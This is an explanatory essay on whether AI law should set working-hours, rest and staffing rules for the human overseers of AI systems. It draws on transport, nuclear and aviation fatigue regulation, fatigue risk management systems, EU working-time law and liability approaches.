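- Railway regulations give designers of automatic train-stopping systems detailed instructions. Displays can use no more than seven colours, and the system must keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. Companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.
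- Nuclear regulations require control rooms to reflect current knowledge of how people work with machines, but leave the details to other documents, including 563 pages of design guidelines.
- Makers of certain medical devices must test whether the intended users can use them effectively. The official guidance is more general, presumably because users and workplaces vary more than they do in trains or reactors.

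The railway example best supports putting numerical limits in the law itself. The medical device rules suggest that regulators can sometimes require a tested result instead. Crootof and colleagues accept that each approach may suit a different setting. They also warn that heavy regulation may be harder to justify where failures do not threaten lives, and that keeping a person in the loop is sometimes not worth the regulation needed to make it work.

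Critics cite the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example of what to avoid because it divided duties between the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, leaving nobody responsible for the system as a whole. It also did not require the organisations using AI to schedule overseers' work to reduce fatigue. The final Act added duties on competence, training, authority and support, but still does not mention schedules.

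This criticism supports regulating schedules, but Crootof and colleagues do not propose a maximum number of hours. The EDPS checklist likewise covers workload quotas without setting one. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat, describes the draft standard on human oversight without calling for limits on hours or staffing. The newsletter's purpose is to report on standards work, so this omission is weak evidence of what unions want. The argument for specific figures therefore depends heavily on the comparison with nuclear power and transport.

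### Objections to fixed numbers

A numerical limit in a sensible range can prevent the worst rosters, even though any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Research on long working days does not identify a single correct limit, and an overseer does not become dangerous one minute after the twelfth hour. The 0.04 percent alcohol cutoff is arbitrary in the same way, but a duty to be "reasonably sober" would be much harder to enforce.

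A badly chosen number is a more serious problem, because an employer can cite it as proof that an exhausting roster is acceptable. Numbers can also have unexpected effects. *Alternative to Minimum Days Off Requirements* (Federal Register, 2011) records that the Nuclear Energy Institute complained of such effects in September 2010, and the alternative 54-hour average took effect in August 2011. Lawmakers could make later corrections easier by putting the duty in the main Act and the figures in secondary rules. The EU did this for X-ray screeners, whose 20-minute limit is in a Commission regulation.

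One number cannot suit every kind of oversight. Nuclear companies similarly argued that evidence from drivers and pilots did not apply to their workers. The NRC replied that the need for sleep is physiological and does not depend on the job. But it accepted that the task affects how well people stay alert, and its limits on working hours differed from those in transport.

AI law could make the same distinction. It could set the same minimum rest for every overseer whose mistakes could cause serious harm before anyone else noticed, and limit continuous monitoring or cases per hour only in the jobs those limits suit. A reviewer who checks the previous day's decisions might need no special hours limit, since the deployer can postpone the work if the reviewer is tired.

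The objection that employers will treat limits as targets is well supported. The 1982 policy set a goal of 40 hours a week and allowed up to 72 when plants needed heavy overtime. Companies later told the NRC that six or more 12-hour shifts in a row had become standard during shutdowns, and six such shifts total exactly 72 hours. More than 80 percent of the exceptions that companies authorised during shutdowns were for exceeding the 72-hour limit.

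Employers can also manipulate averages. POGO (2007), a group that investigates government failings, alleged that the Beaver Valley plant had included unarmed and administrative staff when it calculated security officers' average week, while armed officers were still working 60 to 72 hours. Counting each person's hours separately would prevent this, and a lower average limit over several weeks would stop an employer from using the weekly maximum every week.

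An employer that uses eight-hour shifts might treat a 12-hour limit as permission to lengthen them. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by setting the limit close to the shift length they consider normal and requiring employers to record a reason whenever they exceed it. That would make the law less flexible, and some employers would need more staff.

Even well-chosen limits on hours miss people who are exhausted for reasons other than work. The NRC's guide to the nuclear rule mentions stressful conditions and sleep disorders, which a roster does not show. The agency called limits on hours necessary but not sufficient, so the rule also requires training and fatigue assessments.

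## The case for a duty to manage fatigue risk

A law could require each deployer to find out how tired its overseers become, reduce the risk and show the regulator the results, while setting few or no limits on hours. Supporters of this approach agree that employers should have a binding duty. They object to using shift length as the main control, because a 12-hour shift can leave one person alert and another struggling to stay awake.

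### Why a lawful shift can be unsafe

Honn, Van Dongen and Dawson (2019), in *Working Time Society consensus statements*, trace limits on working hours to the nineteenth century, when reformers wanted to prevent physical exhaustion. Physical fatigue builds up roughly in line with time at work and fades with time off, so maximum shift lengths and minimum breaks control it well. Regulators later applied the same rules to mental fatigue, partly because they were familiar and easy for inspectors to check.

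Mental fatigue follows a different pattern because two processes drive it. The pressure to sleep rises with each hour awake, while the body clock promotes alertness by day and sleep at night. The two largely cancel out during a day shift but combine to make people sleepier during a night shift.

Suppose an overseer wakes at 8 a.m. after several days off and works from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. The shift meets a 12-hour limit, and the days off satisfy any ordinary rule on rest. At 5 a.m., with two hours still to work, the overseer has been awake for 21 hours. A colleague who wakes at 6 a.m. and works from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. has been awake for only 13 hours when the shift ends.

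Biomathematical models, which predict fatigue from the times when people sleep and work, combine the two processes in equations. A much simplified version, with weights chosen only for illustration, is

F = 1 − e^(−h/18) + 0.3 cos(2π(t − 5)/24)

where F is predicted fatigue, h is hours awake and t is the time on a 24-hour clock. The exponential part makes fatigue climb with time awake. The cosine part adds most at 5 a.m. and subtracts most at 5 p.m. The day worker starts at 0.31 and finishes at 0.25, so 12 hours of work produce no overall increase. The night worker starts lower, at 0.20, but reaches 0.76 by 1 a.m. and 0.99 by 5 a.m.

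A rule that capped F at 0.75 would let the day worker finish but stop the night worker just before 1 a.m., whereas a 12-hour limit lets both finish. Honn and colleagues conclude that fixed limits tend to work worst for shifts that fall between about 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. They add that fixed limits can also ban a slightly longer day shift that would have been safe.

Some regulators accept part of this argument. Britain's workplace safety regulator advises that complying with working-time law is not enough to manage fatigue, according to *Occupational and Driving Challenges Within Sleep Medicine*. The EU's aviation safety agency has reached a similar view about night shifts and disrupted schedules, as *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* notes.

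This criticism applies less to the limits for airline pilots, which are already shorter for crews that start at night. But if lawmakers copied only that feature, two overseers who start at the same time would still have the same limit, even if one woke at 8 a.m. and the other slept all afternoon.

### How a fatigue risk management system works

A fatigue risk management system (FRMS) is an organisation's documented process for measuring fatigue risk, reducing it and checking the result. The hospital with the intensive care software would start with a written policy assigning responsibilities. Honn and colleagues recommend that employers be mainly responsible for causes of fatigue at work, such as rosters, and workers for causes outside work, such as how they use their time off. This division is fair only if people know their shifts far enough ahead to plan their sleep. The hospital would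 also need to train clinicians and managers to recognise and respond to fatigue.

The hospital would then look for hazards. *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* (Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) divides the methods for doing this into three kinds. Predictive methods examine a roster before anybody works it, proactive methods check how tired people are on the day, and reactive methods look for fatigue behind errors that have already happened. The paper would require all three in any system called an FRMS.

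A points table is the simplest predictive method. The table in Transport Canada's *Fatigue Risk Management for Employees* gives a roster up to 8 points for each of five features: weekly hours, longest shift, shortest break between shifts, night hours and how often longer breaks occur. Four 12-hour day shifts followed by three days off score 10 points, with 4 for the 48-hour week, 4 for shift length and 2 for the 12-hour breaks. The same four shifts at night score 18, even if only midnight to 6 a.m. counts as night. Five 8-hour nights score 9, slightly less than the four 12-hour day shifts.

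A larger deployer could use a biomathematical model instead. One widely used model, SAFTE, accounts for time awake, the body clock and grogginess just after waking. *The Sleep of Shift Workers in a Remote Mining Operation* describes a validation study of 1,400 railway accidents, which found an association between SAFTE's alertness predictions and the risk of accidents attributed to human factors.

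Another model, SAFE, has a more mixed record. *Sleep, time, and space* summarises a test of the model on 324 airline pilots. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the pilots' own fatigue ratings but only 0.57 with their reaction times, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in reaction time. The model also underestimated fatigue in the evening and overestimated it in the morning.

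Once the hospital knows how likely fatigue is, it has to consider how much harm a mistake would do. Honn and colleagues describe a grid that rates likelihood and consequence on five levels each and combines them into a risk category from low to very high. A tired reviewer who checks yesterday's minor decisions and an equally tired clinician who answers alarms would fall into different categories, and perhaps only the clinician would need immediate relief. Lawmakers could make this distinction with hours limits only by writing a separate limit for each job.

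Organizations can control fatigue risk without shortening shifts. Transport Canada also lists extra breaks, naps, checklists, working in pairs, rotating tasks and moving monotonous work to the daytime. Some of these address the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during sustained monitoring. The fatigue models described here don't predict this decline because they are based on sleep and the body clock, not time at a screen.

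The grid can also justify a longer shift. If the only replacement clinician is an hour late, the hospital can defend keeping the tired one on duty because otherwise alarms would go unanswered. Honn and colleagues would accept such a decision only if the employer had taken reasonable steps to provide enough staff. A warehouse company would find it harder to defend the same decision, since it could stop the robots for an hour and the main consequence would be late parcels.

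Finally, the hospital has to check whether these measures work. Accidents are too rare to reveal much about that, so Honn and colleagues recommend also tracking more frequent signs of trouble, such as short sleep, symptoms of fatigue and minor errors. According to guidance from the Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority, written records allow internal and external auditors to check the system against its own safety objectives.

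### Five layers of defence

Drew Dawson and Kirsty McCulloch proposed much of this structure in *Managing fatigue* (2005). They treated a fatigue-related accident as the last step in a sequence that an employer can interrupt earlier. The first two columns below follow the version of their scheme published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2006), and the third applies it to AI oversight.

| Step towards an accident | How the employer detects it | Possible response for an AI overseer |
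|---|---|---|
| Too little opportunity to sleep | Hours rules, roster scores, fatigue models | Lengthen the gap between shifts |
| Too little sleep obtained | Record of recent sleep and time awake | Start later or swap the shift |
| Symptoms of fatigue | Checklists, self-ratings, physiological monitoring | Take a break, a nap or another task |
| Errors | Error reports and analysis | Have a second person check risky decisions |
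| Accident or other incident | Investigation | Change the roster or the alarms |

An hours limit acts only on the first step. For the second, Dawson and McCulloch proposed thresholds based on how much a person has slept in the past 24 and 48 hours. The usual figures are five hours and 12 hours. Both researchers also worked on the training materials in Transport Canada's *Fatigue Risk Management System for the Canadian Aviation Industry* (2007), and Transport Canada's guide for employees turns the thresholds into a score:

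score = 4 × (hours below 5 in the past 24) + 2 × (hours below 12 in the past 48) + (hours awake beyond the 48-hour sleep total)

Any part of the score that would be negative counts as zero. A worker who scores 1 to 4 talks to a supervisor and takes precautions. One who scores 5 to 10 files a fatigue report, and the supervisor arranges checks and may reassign tasks. A worker who scores above 10 should not start the shift until fit.

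Suppose the overseer who woke at 8 a.m. had slept eight hours on each of the last two nights. At 7 p.m. the score is zero. The overseer passes 16 hours awake at midnight, and from then on each hour adds a point, so the score is

21 − 16 = 5

at 5 a.m. and 7 at the end of the shift. A manager can do this calculation before the shift begins and move the overseer from monitoring to another task for the last few hours.

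Suppose the overseer works two more nights and sleeps from 8 a.m. to 1 p.m. between shifts. *Data‐Driven Scheduling Strategies to Minimize Fatigue in Rotating Night‐Shift Nurses* suggests this sleep period for nurses who move from a day shift to two nights. When the third night begins, the overseer has slept only 10 of the past 48 hours, which adds 4 points. By 7 a.m. the overseer has been awake for 18 hours, 8 more than the 10 hours slept, which adds 8 points and brings the score to 12. That is above the highest threshold, even though all three shifts were lawful and the overseer made a reasonable effort to sleep between them.

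The score also has weaknesses. It doesn't account for the time of day, so a manager should use it with the roster points, which count night hours. Naps lower it a lot. If the overseer had slept from 3 to 5 p.m. before the first night, the score at 7 a.m. would be zero instead of 7.

A regulator would also have to define "past 24 hours". The figures above count back from the start of the shift. If a supervisor counted back from 5 a.m. on the first night instead, the overseer would have had three hours' sleep in the past 24 hours and 11 in the past 48, giving a score of 8 + 2 + 10 = 20.

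Dawson and McCulloch called their thresholds preliminary because they lacked data for particular tasks and industries. Later studies have produced different figures. *Prioritizing sleep for healthy work schedules* reports that sleep thresholds of 6.5 hours in 24 and eight hours in 48 predicted fatigue-related accidents among lorry drivers, and that airline crews made more errors after less than six hours' sleep in 24. A threshold of five hours may therefore be too low for some jobs. It could still prompt a conversation with a supervisor, but it would be a poor legal test of fitness to work.

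### How aviation combines an FRMS with fixed limits

Lawmakers can use both numerical limits and a process for managing fatigue. *Fatigue Management Approaches*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, describes two methods that ICAO's standards support. An airline can follow the state's duty limits and deal with remaining fatigue through its general safety management, or it can run a fatigue risk management system (FRMS) that the state has approved.

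American law lets an airline exceed a limit on crew hours only if the FAA approves a fatigue risk management system that provides "at least an equivalent level of safety" (section 117.7, reproduced in eCFR's *Fatigue risk management system*). The system must include a policy, training, fatigue reports, monitoring of crews, incident reports and an evaluation of performance. Even airlines that stay within the limits need a simpler fatigue risk management plan, because Congress required one in 2010 (FAA, 2014).

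The sample approval in FAA (2016) applies only to the sections of the rules that it lists, so an airline allowed to exceed the limit on flying time would still have to follow the rules on rest.

The airline shows equivalent safety by comparing the proposed operation with a similar one within the limits, according to FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements*. It must then collect data and submit its analysis for the agency to validate, according to FAA's *ALPA Flight Time/Duty Time Seminar* (2016). The data can include how much pilots sleep during the flight, how well they perform on cognitive tests and how tired they say they are.

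Sprajcer and colleagues recommend a similar combination for other industries, with three zones divided by a lower and an upper limit. For a shift, for example, the limits might be eight and 12 hours. An employer whose rosters stay below every lower limit would need no extra controls. Between the limits, it would have to assess the risk and offset it, and above an upper limit it probably could not make the work safe. They point out that regulators can tighten the basic limits under this arrangement, because employers that need more flexibility have another way to comply.

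The American test of equivalence would be hard to apply to AI oversight without fixed limits, because the regulator would have nothing to compare a roster with. In aviation, "equivalent" has a clear meaning only because Part 117 already defines an ordinary, acceptable flight. For an AI law without such limits, the most practical benchmark is probably the same overseers' performance when rested.

### What an AI deployer would have to do

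A duty based on these systems could begin by requiring the deployer to score every shift for fatigue risk before publishing a roster, record the results and explain what it would do about the worst shifts. The deployer would also give overseers a way to report, before starting a shift, that they had slept too little.

The deployer would then compare the share of planted test errors that overseers catch by day and at night, as the deliberate-error mode in the Spanish guide would allow. Suppose a warehouse company plants 200 faults in each period, and operators catch 90 percent by day and 80 percent at night. The standard error of the difference is

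√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 10 points. With only 20 faults in each period, the standard error would be 11 points and the same gap would tell the company very little.

This measure would let a law specify a result. For example, the law could require that overseers' detection rate in the last two hours of a night shift stay within five percentage points of their own rate when rested. The deployer could meet that target with shorter shifts, more breaks, better alarms or a second operator. Lawmakers or regulators would still have to choose the number, but it would concern the overseer's ability to catch errors, which is the reason for having an overseer.

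Night shifts may have fewer staff or harder cases, so a gap in performance between day and night does not prove that fatigue is the cause. The deployer would also need workload records for the same hours, such as alerts per person, average handling time and the longest queue. Tests with planted faults may overstate how well overseers perform, because the faults interrupt a monotonous watch and people may learn to recognise them.

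Overseers would need to be able to report fatigue without being blamed. Honn and colleagues recommend a "just culture", in which staff and managers agree on which actions deserve blame. Under such a culture, an AI overseer who admits to having slept only three hours would keep the shift's pay, and a colleague would take over the screen. For many years, Air New Zealand had its pilots enter a fatigue rating into the aircraft's computer shortly before landing. A deployer could likewise ask overseers for a rating at fixed times, so that it collects reports from ordinary nights and not just after mistakes.

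Sprajcer and colleagues would also require workers to tell their employer when they have not slept enough to work safely. Employers could use that duty to shift blame. A hospital that rosters a doctor for back-to-back nights could argue afterwards that the doctor should have spoken up. An AI law that adopted this duty should protect anyone who reports, and should not let employers use a missing report to excuse a bad roster.

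### Small firms and weak regulators

A fatigue risk management system (FRMS) costs more to run than a limit on hours. Honn and colleagues report that when Australia introduced such systems in road transport, small operators often lacked the money and skills to use them. A clinic with three doctors and one AI system would have the same problem, and it could never plant enough faults to learn much from the results.

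The combined approach largely answers this objection, because a small deployer could follow simple, fairly strict limits and skip the rest. Honn and colleagues also suggest that small firms use templates based on larger organisations' systems. AI providers are well placed to supply these templates, since they sell the same product to many deployers and could pool the results of planted tests.

Regulators may struggle even more than small firms. An inspector needs no knowledge of sleep to see that a 14-hour shift exceeds a 12-hour limit, but needs some expertise to judge whether a hospital's risk assessment is sound. Honn and colleagues say that Australian road regulators are often short of resources and skills, and they warn that a badly run fatigue risk management system can amount to deregulation. The employer can then schedule longer hours without anyone checking that the safeguards exist.

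This is a serious problem for AI law, because the authorities that enforce it also handle discrimination, data quality and technical documentation, and few of their staff will be experts on shift work. The general duty that American nuclear plants had before 2009 failed for a similar reason, since the NRC could not say when hours became unreasonable. An FRMS duty would give inspectors more to examine, including scores, test results and reports. But without any outer limit, every dispute would be between the deployer's consultants and an official with less information.

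*Healthcare staff fatigue* points out that a "flexible" approach may be very important to industries that start with few staff, heavy demand and a history of unregulated hours. Those industries can also abuse flexibility most easily. For example, a hospital that cannot fill its rosters has a strong reason to judge its long shifts an acceptable risk.

### Self-serving data and borrowed models

The deployer collects most of the evidence the regulator would use to judge it. Sprajcer and colleagues warn that inspectors may be unable to discourage "rational 'cheating'". A deployer could plant easy faults, put them all in the first hour of a shift or warn the operators in advance. To reduce this risk, the law could require the provider or an outside auditor to choose the faults and their timing, and the deployer to keep the raw results.

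Sleep records are harder to verify. No breath or blood test can show how much a person has slept, according to a Medical Xpress (2023) article on tired drivers. An overseer who would lose a night's pay by admitting to four hours' sleep may report six. Many people, such as new parents and shift workers, also can't just decide to sleep more, according to the same article. Self-reported sleep is useful for helping individuals, but a regulator should give more weight to rosters and detection rates.

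Insurers could apply some of the pressure that regulators cannot. Honn and colleagues suggest that insurers set premiums according to measured fatigue risk and refuse to pay when a company has broken the rules of its own fatigue risk management system. This would make employers bear more of the cost of accidents. It could also encourage them to write vague rules and keep fewer records, unless the law specified what rules and records were required.

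Researchers have tested fatigue models mainly on pilots, train crews and similar workers. Honn and colleagues caution that a model validated on American railways may not suit other operations, partly because people use their time off differently. They consider the models suitable only for comparing schedules. A hospital can therefore use a model to tell whether a new roster is worse than its old one, but not whether either is safe enough. *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* adds that the models are based on group data and do not account for individual differences or the task a person is doing.

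An AI deployer therefore cannot use a fatigue model's score as proof of compliance, but it could use the model to pick out the riskiest shifts and plant more test faults in them. If overseers still catch most of the faults on shifts the model rates as dangerous, or miss more of them on shifts it rates as safe, the deployer should trust the test results over the model.

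## The case for adding nothing specific to AI

A legislature could require human oversight and leave overseers' hours, rest and staffing levels to other laws. Four arguments support this approach: general employment law already covers overseers, detailed rules belong in the law of each sector, courts can make organisations pay for poor oversight, and human oversight is too weak a safeguard to justify the extra spending.

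### What general working-time law requires

EU employers must already follow limits on working hours when they roster overseers. The European Union's *Directive 2003/88/EC* (2003), usually called the Working Time Directive, requires member states to put the following limits into national law.

| Subject | General rule | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rest | 11 hours in a row in every 24 | Certain activities; collective agreements |
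| Breaks | A break in any working day longer than six hours, with its length left to collective agreements or national law | Certain activities; collective agreements |
| Weekly rest | 35 hours in a row, or 24 where working conditions justify it | Certain activities; collective agreements |
| Weekly hours | An average of 48, normally over no more than four months | Individual opt-out; longer averaging periods |
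| Night work | An average of 8 hours in 24, or a fixed maximum of 8 for especially hazardous or demanding work | Certain activities; collective agreements |

The rule on daily rest allows at most 13 hours of work a day, so the intensive care clinician who is 15 hours into a shift would be over the limit. Article 26(3) of the AI Act leaves the hospital's duties under such laws in place.

The directive also requires employers who organise work in a set pattern to take account of the principle of adapting work to the worker, particularly to relieve monotony, and to pay special attention to breaks. The EU's general health and safety directive of 1989, which makes employers responsible for protecting their workers, applies in full too. These duties come closer to addressing the vigilance decrement than anything in the AI Act. A labour inspector could use them against a company that left one person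 at a warehouse dashboard all night.

National governments could also make more use of the rule on night work. The fixed eight-hour maximum covers jobs that involve "heavy physical or mental strain", and national law or collective agreements define which jobs those are. If a country included overnight supervision of a gas network, the operator could not work a 12-hour night, and the AI Act would not need to be amended.

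### Gaps in the protection

The general limits still allow very long weeks. An overseer could work six 13-hour days, with 11 hours off between them and 35 hours off at the end, for a total of

6 × 13 = 78 hours

before deducting breaks. American nuclear workers may normally work no more than 72 hours in seven days. The 48-hour average does not prevent such weeks either, because over 17 weeks it allows 816 hours. An employer could schedule ten 78-hour weeks in a row and still have 36 hours left for the other seven.

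Averages matter at night too. The calculation leaves out one rest day a week, so four 12-hour nights come to

(4 × 12) / 6 = 8 hours

a day, which is exactly the limit. An employer could repeat that roster every week, although it scored 18 points in Transport Canada's table, twice as many as five 8-hour nights. As for breaks, someone who works a six-hour shift has no right to one, although the vigilance decrement can set in within half an hour.

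The exemptions are widest in some of the places where a missed alarm could do most harm. Member states may relax the rules on daily rest, breaks and night work for hospitals, gas and electricity supply, and surveillance that requires someone to be present at all times. An intensive care clinician or a gas network operator may therefore lose protection that a recruiter checking AI scores in an office keeps. Employers must normally give exempted workers equivalent rest later, which helps them recover but does not reduce the risk to a patient who deteriorates in the fifteenth hour of a clinician's shift.

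Another exemption covers managers and others with "autonomous decision-taking powers". An employer might try to apply it to overseers, since they must have authority to override the system. This should fail, because the exemption is for people whose hours are not measured or who can set their own, and the employer sets and measures the hours of an overseer on a roster.

The opt-out applies only to the 48-hour average. In a country that allows it, a worker can agree to exceed that average, and the employer may not punish anyone who refuses. Authorities can restrict the practice on health or safety grounds. Unless they do, an overseer who wants the extra pay could work 78-hour weeks on day shifts throughout the year.

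All these rules are mainly meant to protect workers. The directive defines "adequate rest" as enough to stop tired workers from injuring themselves, their colleagues "or others", but the articles that rely on this definition concern transport workers and fishing crews. The focus on workers hardly matters in a warehouse, because the person a faulty robot hits is probably a colleague. But a tired recruiter who rejects good applicants injures nobody at work, so a labour inspector has little reason to intervene.

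The directive generally does not cover self-employed reviewers. It also does not cover reviewers outside the EU, so it would not apply if a European bank sent its loan reviews to a contractor in India. The AI Act, by contrast, applies globally to companies that put AI on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley. If the Act limited reviewers' hours, the bank would have to ensure that its contractor complied, though a European inspector would find this hard to check.

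The EU's Working Time Directive does not apply where other EU law sets more specific working-time rules for an occupation. EU lawmakers have set such rules for pilots and lorry drivers, whose mistakes can kill people outside the company. They could do the same for some AI overseers without changing the general rules.

### Hours law in the United States

American employment law provides much less protection. The U.S. Department of Labor's *How many hours per day or per week can an employee work?* says that the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on pay and hours, does not limit how long anyone aged 16 or over can work in a day or a week. The limits for pilots, lorry drivers and nuclear workers come from the rules of their own sectors.

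The Act discourages long weeks by making employers pay more for hours beyond 40, as MTAS's *Requirements of the Act*, guidance from a University of Tennessee agency that advises local governments, explains. Suppose an overseer earns $30 an hour and gets one and a half times that for overtime. An 80-hour week costs the employer

(40 × 30) + (40 × 45) = $3,000

whereas two people working 40 hours each cost $2,400. The employer saves $600 a week by hiring a second person, unless that person's recruitment, training and benefits cost more than this. Doctors and many other salaried professionals have no right to overtime pay under the Act, so a hospital would not save anything by sending the clinician home on time.

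### Sector rules and the simplification of the AI Act

The AI Act covers jobs as different as shortlisting applicants and controlling a power grid. Regulators set hours limits for pilots, nuclear workers and X-ray screeners separately, which is a good reason to doubt that one limit could suit every AI overseer.

Industry groups have made a broader version of this argument about the whole Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the digital technology trade association, argues that a law covering every sector runs into "structural limits" for products that already have their own safety rules. It proposes putting the AI requirements for those products into sector law. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), business organisations complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" and warned that developing a high-risk system could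 cost a small or medium-sized company up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that.

The statement attributes the €319,000 to the European Commission's original impact assessment. But *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the same assessment put companies' maximum costs at €10,000, and that the Commission later accepted that several of its estimates might be too low. The two figures presumably measure different things. Neither helps much in estimating the cost of staffing requirements, because the industry's estimate covers companies that develop AI systems, while a limit on hours would mainly affect the organisations that use them.

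Lawmakers accepted part of the industry's case in July 2026 when, among other changes, they relaxed a uniform duty on staff training. The AI Act had required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to take measures to support that understanding. According to its recitals, a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones.

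According to Niestadt, the Commission expected its changes to the training duty to save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half of its estimated total savings. The final saving will probably be smaller, because the Commission had proposed removing the duty from companies altogether. Still, lawmakers who found a training duty too rigid would probably object to a fixed limit on hours for every deployer.

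They also exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act. The Commission can instead add requirements for AI under the EU's machinery regulation, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). This could affect the warehouse robots. Any new rules on overseeing them would have to come from a law about how manufacturers build machines, and such a law is unlikely to limit night shifts.

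Moving detail to sector law therefore protects overseers only if someone then writes the sector rule. DIGITALEUROPE's position paper asks lawmakers to ensure that sector measures do not add to the AI Act's requirements. Under that limit, if the Act contained no staffing rule, sector regulators could not adopt one.

Others objected to the shift towards sector law while lawmakers were negotiating. MLex's *Safety bodies, experts warn against softening EU AI Act's overlap* (2026) reports a warning from AI safety organisations and experts, some of whom were helping to write the Act's standards. Niestadt notes that European doctors feared changes to medical device law could make the Act's safeguards inapplicable. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving medical devices into the group of products exempt from most of the Act. If that happened, the hospital would no longer have a duty under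 the Act to give its overseers "necessary support", and any such duty would have to come from medical device law.

In the United States, some supporters of stronger protection for workers also prefer sector rules. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, an overview of American bills that require a human in the loop, Khan (2026) finds that the bills are emerging mostly sector by sector and suggests that the strongest protections may come from detailed rules for each sector and from collective agreements. One California bill on critical infrastructure would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model, and an earlier version prohibited performance targets that might push them to accept the model's recommendations. The bills Khan describes are about authority, evidence and protected tasks, and none limits hours.

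A power grid already has a specialist regulator that could set fatigue and staffing requirements, but recruitment generally does not. If lawmakers left these requirements to sector rules, only general employment law would apply to most recruiters.

### Pricing poor oversight through liability

Courts could also make organisations pay for the harm that poor oversight causes, and let them decide how many people to hire. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, analyses this approach with the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to decide whether someone took reasonable care. An organisation is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

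B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

In the earlier example, a fourth overseer would cost the gas company €60,000 a year and prevent an average of €150,000 of harm. Leaving the post empty would be negligent, and a company that expected to pay for all that harm would fill it. Victims would not even have to recover the full amount. The company saves money by hiring as long as it expects to pay for more than

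60,000 / 150,000 = 40 percent

of the harm. In the example it paid for only 20 percent, so victims would have to recover more than twice as much as they did. Insurers could add to the pressure, Htin suggests, by charging more when a company leaves out a worthwhile precaution. They also see claims from many companies and may notice patterns that a single employer would miss or hide.

Htin also explains why negligence law is hard to apply to AI oversight. When a hospital buys software because it can find tumours that doctors cannot see, nobody can say how much effort a doctor should put into checking it. Courts may then assume from the accident itself that someone was careless. The blame can also fall on the wrong person. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. A clinician who misses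 an alarm at 4 a.m. could likewise take the blame for a roster that a manager wrote.

Rosters avoid part of this problem, because the cost of another overseer is easy to calculate. Causation is harder to prove, because a patient's family would have to show that fatigue made the clinician miss the alarm. The NRC's staff thought investigators could not prove this objectively. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps some victims of AI by letting courts presume a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Htin describes this as shifting the burden to the developer, so it would not help a family whose complaint is about the hospital's staffing.

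Some people would never sue. A job applicant who loses an interview because a reviewer was rushing, for example, has no way of knowing that was the reason.

Under Htin's proposal, deployers would have a duty to design the work around human abilities and to train overseers for the system's failures. They would also report serious failures to a central database. Following a recognised standard would count as evidence of reasonable care. Htin's examples of precautions concern screens, procedures and training, but a published limit on hours or a minimum number of overseers could serve the same purpose. Liability would probably work better with a staffing rule, because judges and insurers could compare a roster with a published figure.

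### Oversight that fails when people are rested

A more fundamental objection is that many overseers would miss the errors anyway. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, by relying on that oversight, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Agencies and their suppliers can then blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong.

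Green doubts that governments could solve this by improving the oversight, because the improvements would have limits and could lend an algorithm even more legitimacy. Green does not want governments simply to remove the people, and instead proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead, and the agency might end up not using the algorithm.

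Applying this argument to staffing rules is a natural inference. If an agency could show that its reviewers had 11 hours' rest and a light caseload, the public might trust a benefits algorithm that was still wrong about thousands of people.

There is evidence that oversight can fail without fatigue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. Htin describes an experiment in which every participant followed a robot's directions during a simulated fire, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier and there was a clearly marked exit. More rest would probably not have changed either result much.

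AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, make the problem worse. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a person cannot approve each action an agent takes, and approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends automated checks and limits on what a system may do without further authorisation. For example, a company could let an agent make payments of up to €1,000 by itself but require a person to approve larger ones. If 5 percent of 400 daily payments are above that limit, the reviewer has 20 to check. A tired reviewer with 20 payments might well catch more errors than a rested one with 400.

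Lawmakers can also ban a use of AI, which removes the need for fatigue and staffing rules for the people who would have overseen it. Khan notes that Texas banned the use of algorithms to deny health care benefits in 2025.

### Rest as one condition among several

The usual reply is that good oversight requires rest, even if rest alone is not enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports the view that overseers are effective only if they can change the outcome, know enough about what is happening, have self-control and have the right intentions. Fatigue most directly threatens self-control, but an overseer who falls asleep also doesn't know what is happening.

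If every condition has to hold, improvements in one make the others more valuable. Suppose an overseer catches an error only when alert, when the screen shows enough evidence and when free to act on it, and that these are independent. The share of errors caught is

C = a × e × f

Suppose a is 0.6 for a tired overseer and 0.9 for a rested one, while e is 0.5 and f is 0.8 for both. The tired overseer catches 24 percent of errors and the rested one 36 percent. Perfect alertness would raise this only to 40 percent, which supports Green's doubts. If the company improves the screen so that e rises to 0.9, the tired overseer catches 43 percent and the rested one 65 percent.

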